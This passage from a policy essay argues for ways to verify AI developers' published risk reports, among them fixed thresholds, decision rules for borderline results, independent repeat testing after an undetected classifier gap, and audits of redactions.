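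Publishing a threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Anthropic publishes thresholds, but the August *Risk Report* lists updated ones for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may well be better, but a reader can't rule out that a developer changed a threshold because a model was about to cross it. A developer could address this concern by reporting each result against both the old and new thresholds for at least one cycle.

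A threshold also needs a rule for unclear results. If a company's best estimate is 1.97 and its limit is two, the chance that it has crossed the limit is nearly even with any realistic margin of error. A rule to act unless the evidence shows the value is below two would lead to the opposite decision from a rule to act once the evidence shows it is above two. The company should choose between these rules before it knows the number, for the same reason that a plant and its regulator should agree beforehand on what follows if the guards lose.

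Of the four remedies, only repeating the test can show that the test itself was wrong. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and skilled evaluators matter as well as access. Repeat tests are needed even when a developer is honest. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". Reviewers could not have found the gap by reading documents, because the people who wrote them didn't know about it.

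Regular testing of the running system might have revealed the gap. If each monthly test had a 30% chance of detecting it, the chance of missing it eleven times in a row would be about 2%. The second body should write its own questions, because two laboratories that use the same set will miss the same problems. The American and British government institutes are obvious candidates for biological and chemical tests, and the NNSA's laboratories for nuclear ones. They could publish a single sentence on whether the developer's public claim was accurate, too favourable or too pessimistic.

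For most catastrophic-misuse tests, a repeat test by a public body would probably give outsiders the most assurance, since the details are too dangerous to publish and a mistake could kill many people. It is also the slowest and most expensive remedy. Redaction statements and fixed thresholds could start with the next report.

### Records that would settle the dispute

The disagreement between developers and their critics is partly factual. Developers believe that their public reports represent the test results fairly, while critics suspect that redaction makes the results look better than they are. Reviewers with full access could check by comparing the public and unredacted versions claim by claim and recording whether the private evidence made each claim look stronger, weaker or the same.

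Suppose reviewers found 20 claims that looked either stronger or weaker once they had read the private evidence. If redaction were neutral, about ten would look weaker. Fifteen or more would look weaker by chance only about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the public versions make the companies look better than the full evidence does. The claims would have to come from several developers and reports, because one careless editor could skew every claim in a document. Reviewers should also choose the claims before reading the private evidence, or they may remember mainly the surprising ones.

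The reasons for secrecy need a separate check. A panel with the right clearances could read a random sample of redacted passages and judge whether each would have helped an attacker, a competitor, or only a critic of the company. If nearly all would have helped an attacker, the developers' case for secrecy would be much stronger. If a large share would have helped only critics, that would justify no longer letting the company decide what to redact.

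Training methods go out of date, so a passage that would have helped a competitor in 2026 may be no use to one by 2029. SB 53 requires developers to keep their unredacted documents for five years but does not require their release. If developers had to publish passages redacted for commercial reasons after, say, three years, unless they could show continuing harm, outsiders could compare the redacted and original text. A hash commitment made at the start would show that nobody had changed the original since. Biological and nuclear details would need a separate review because they can stay dangerous for much longer.
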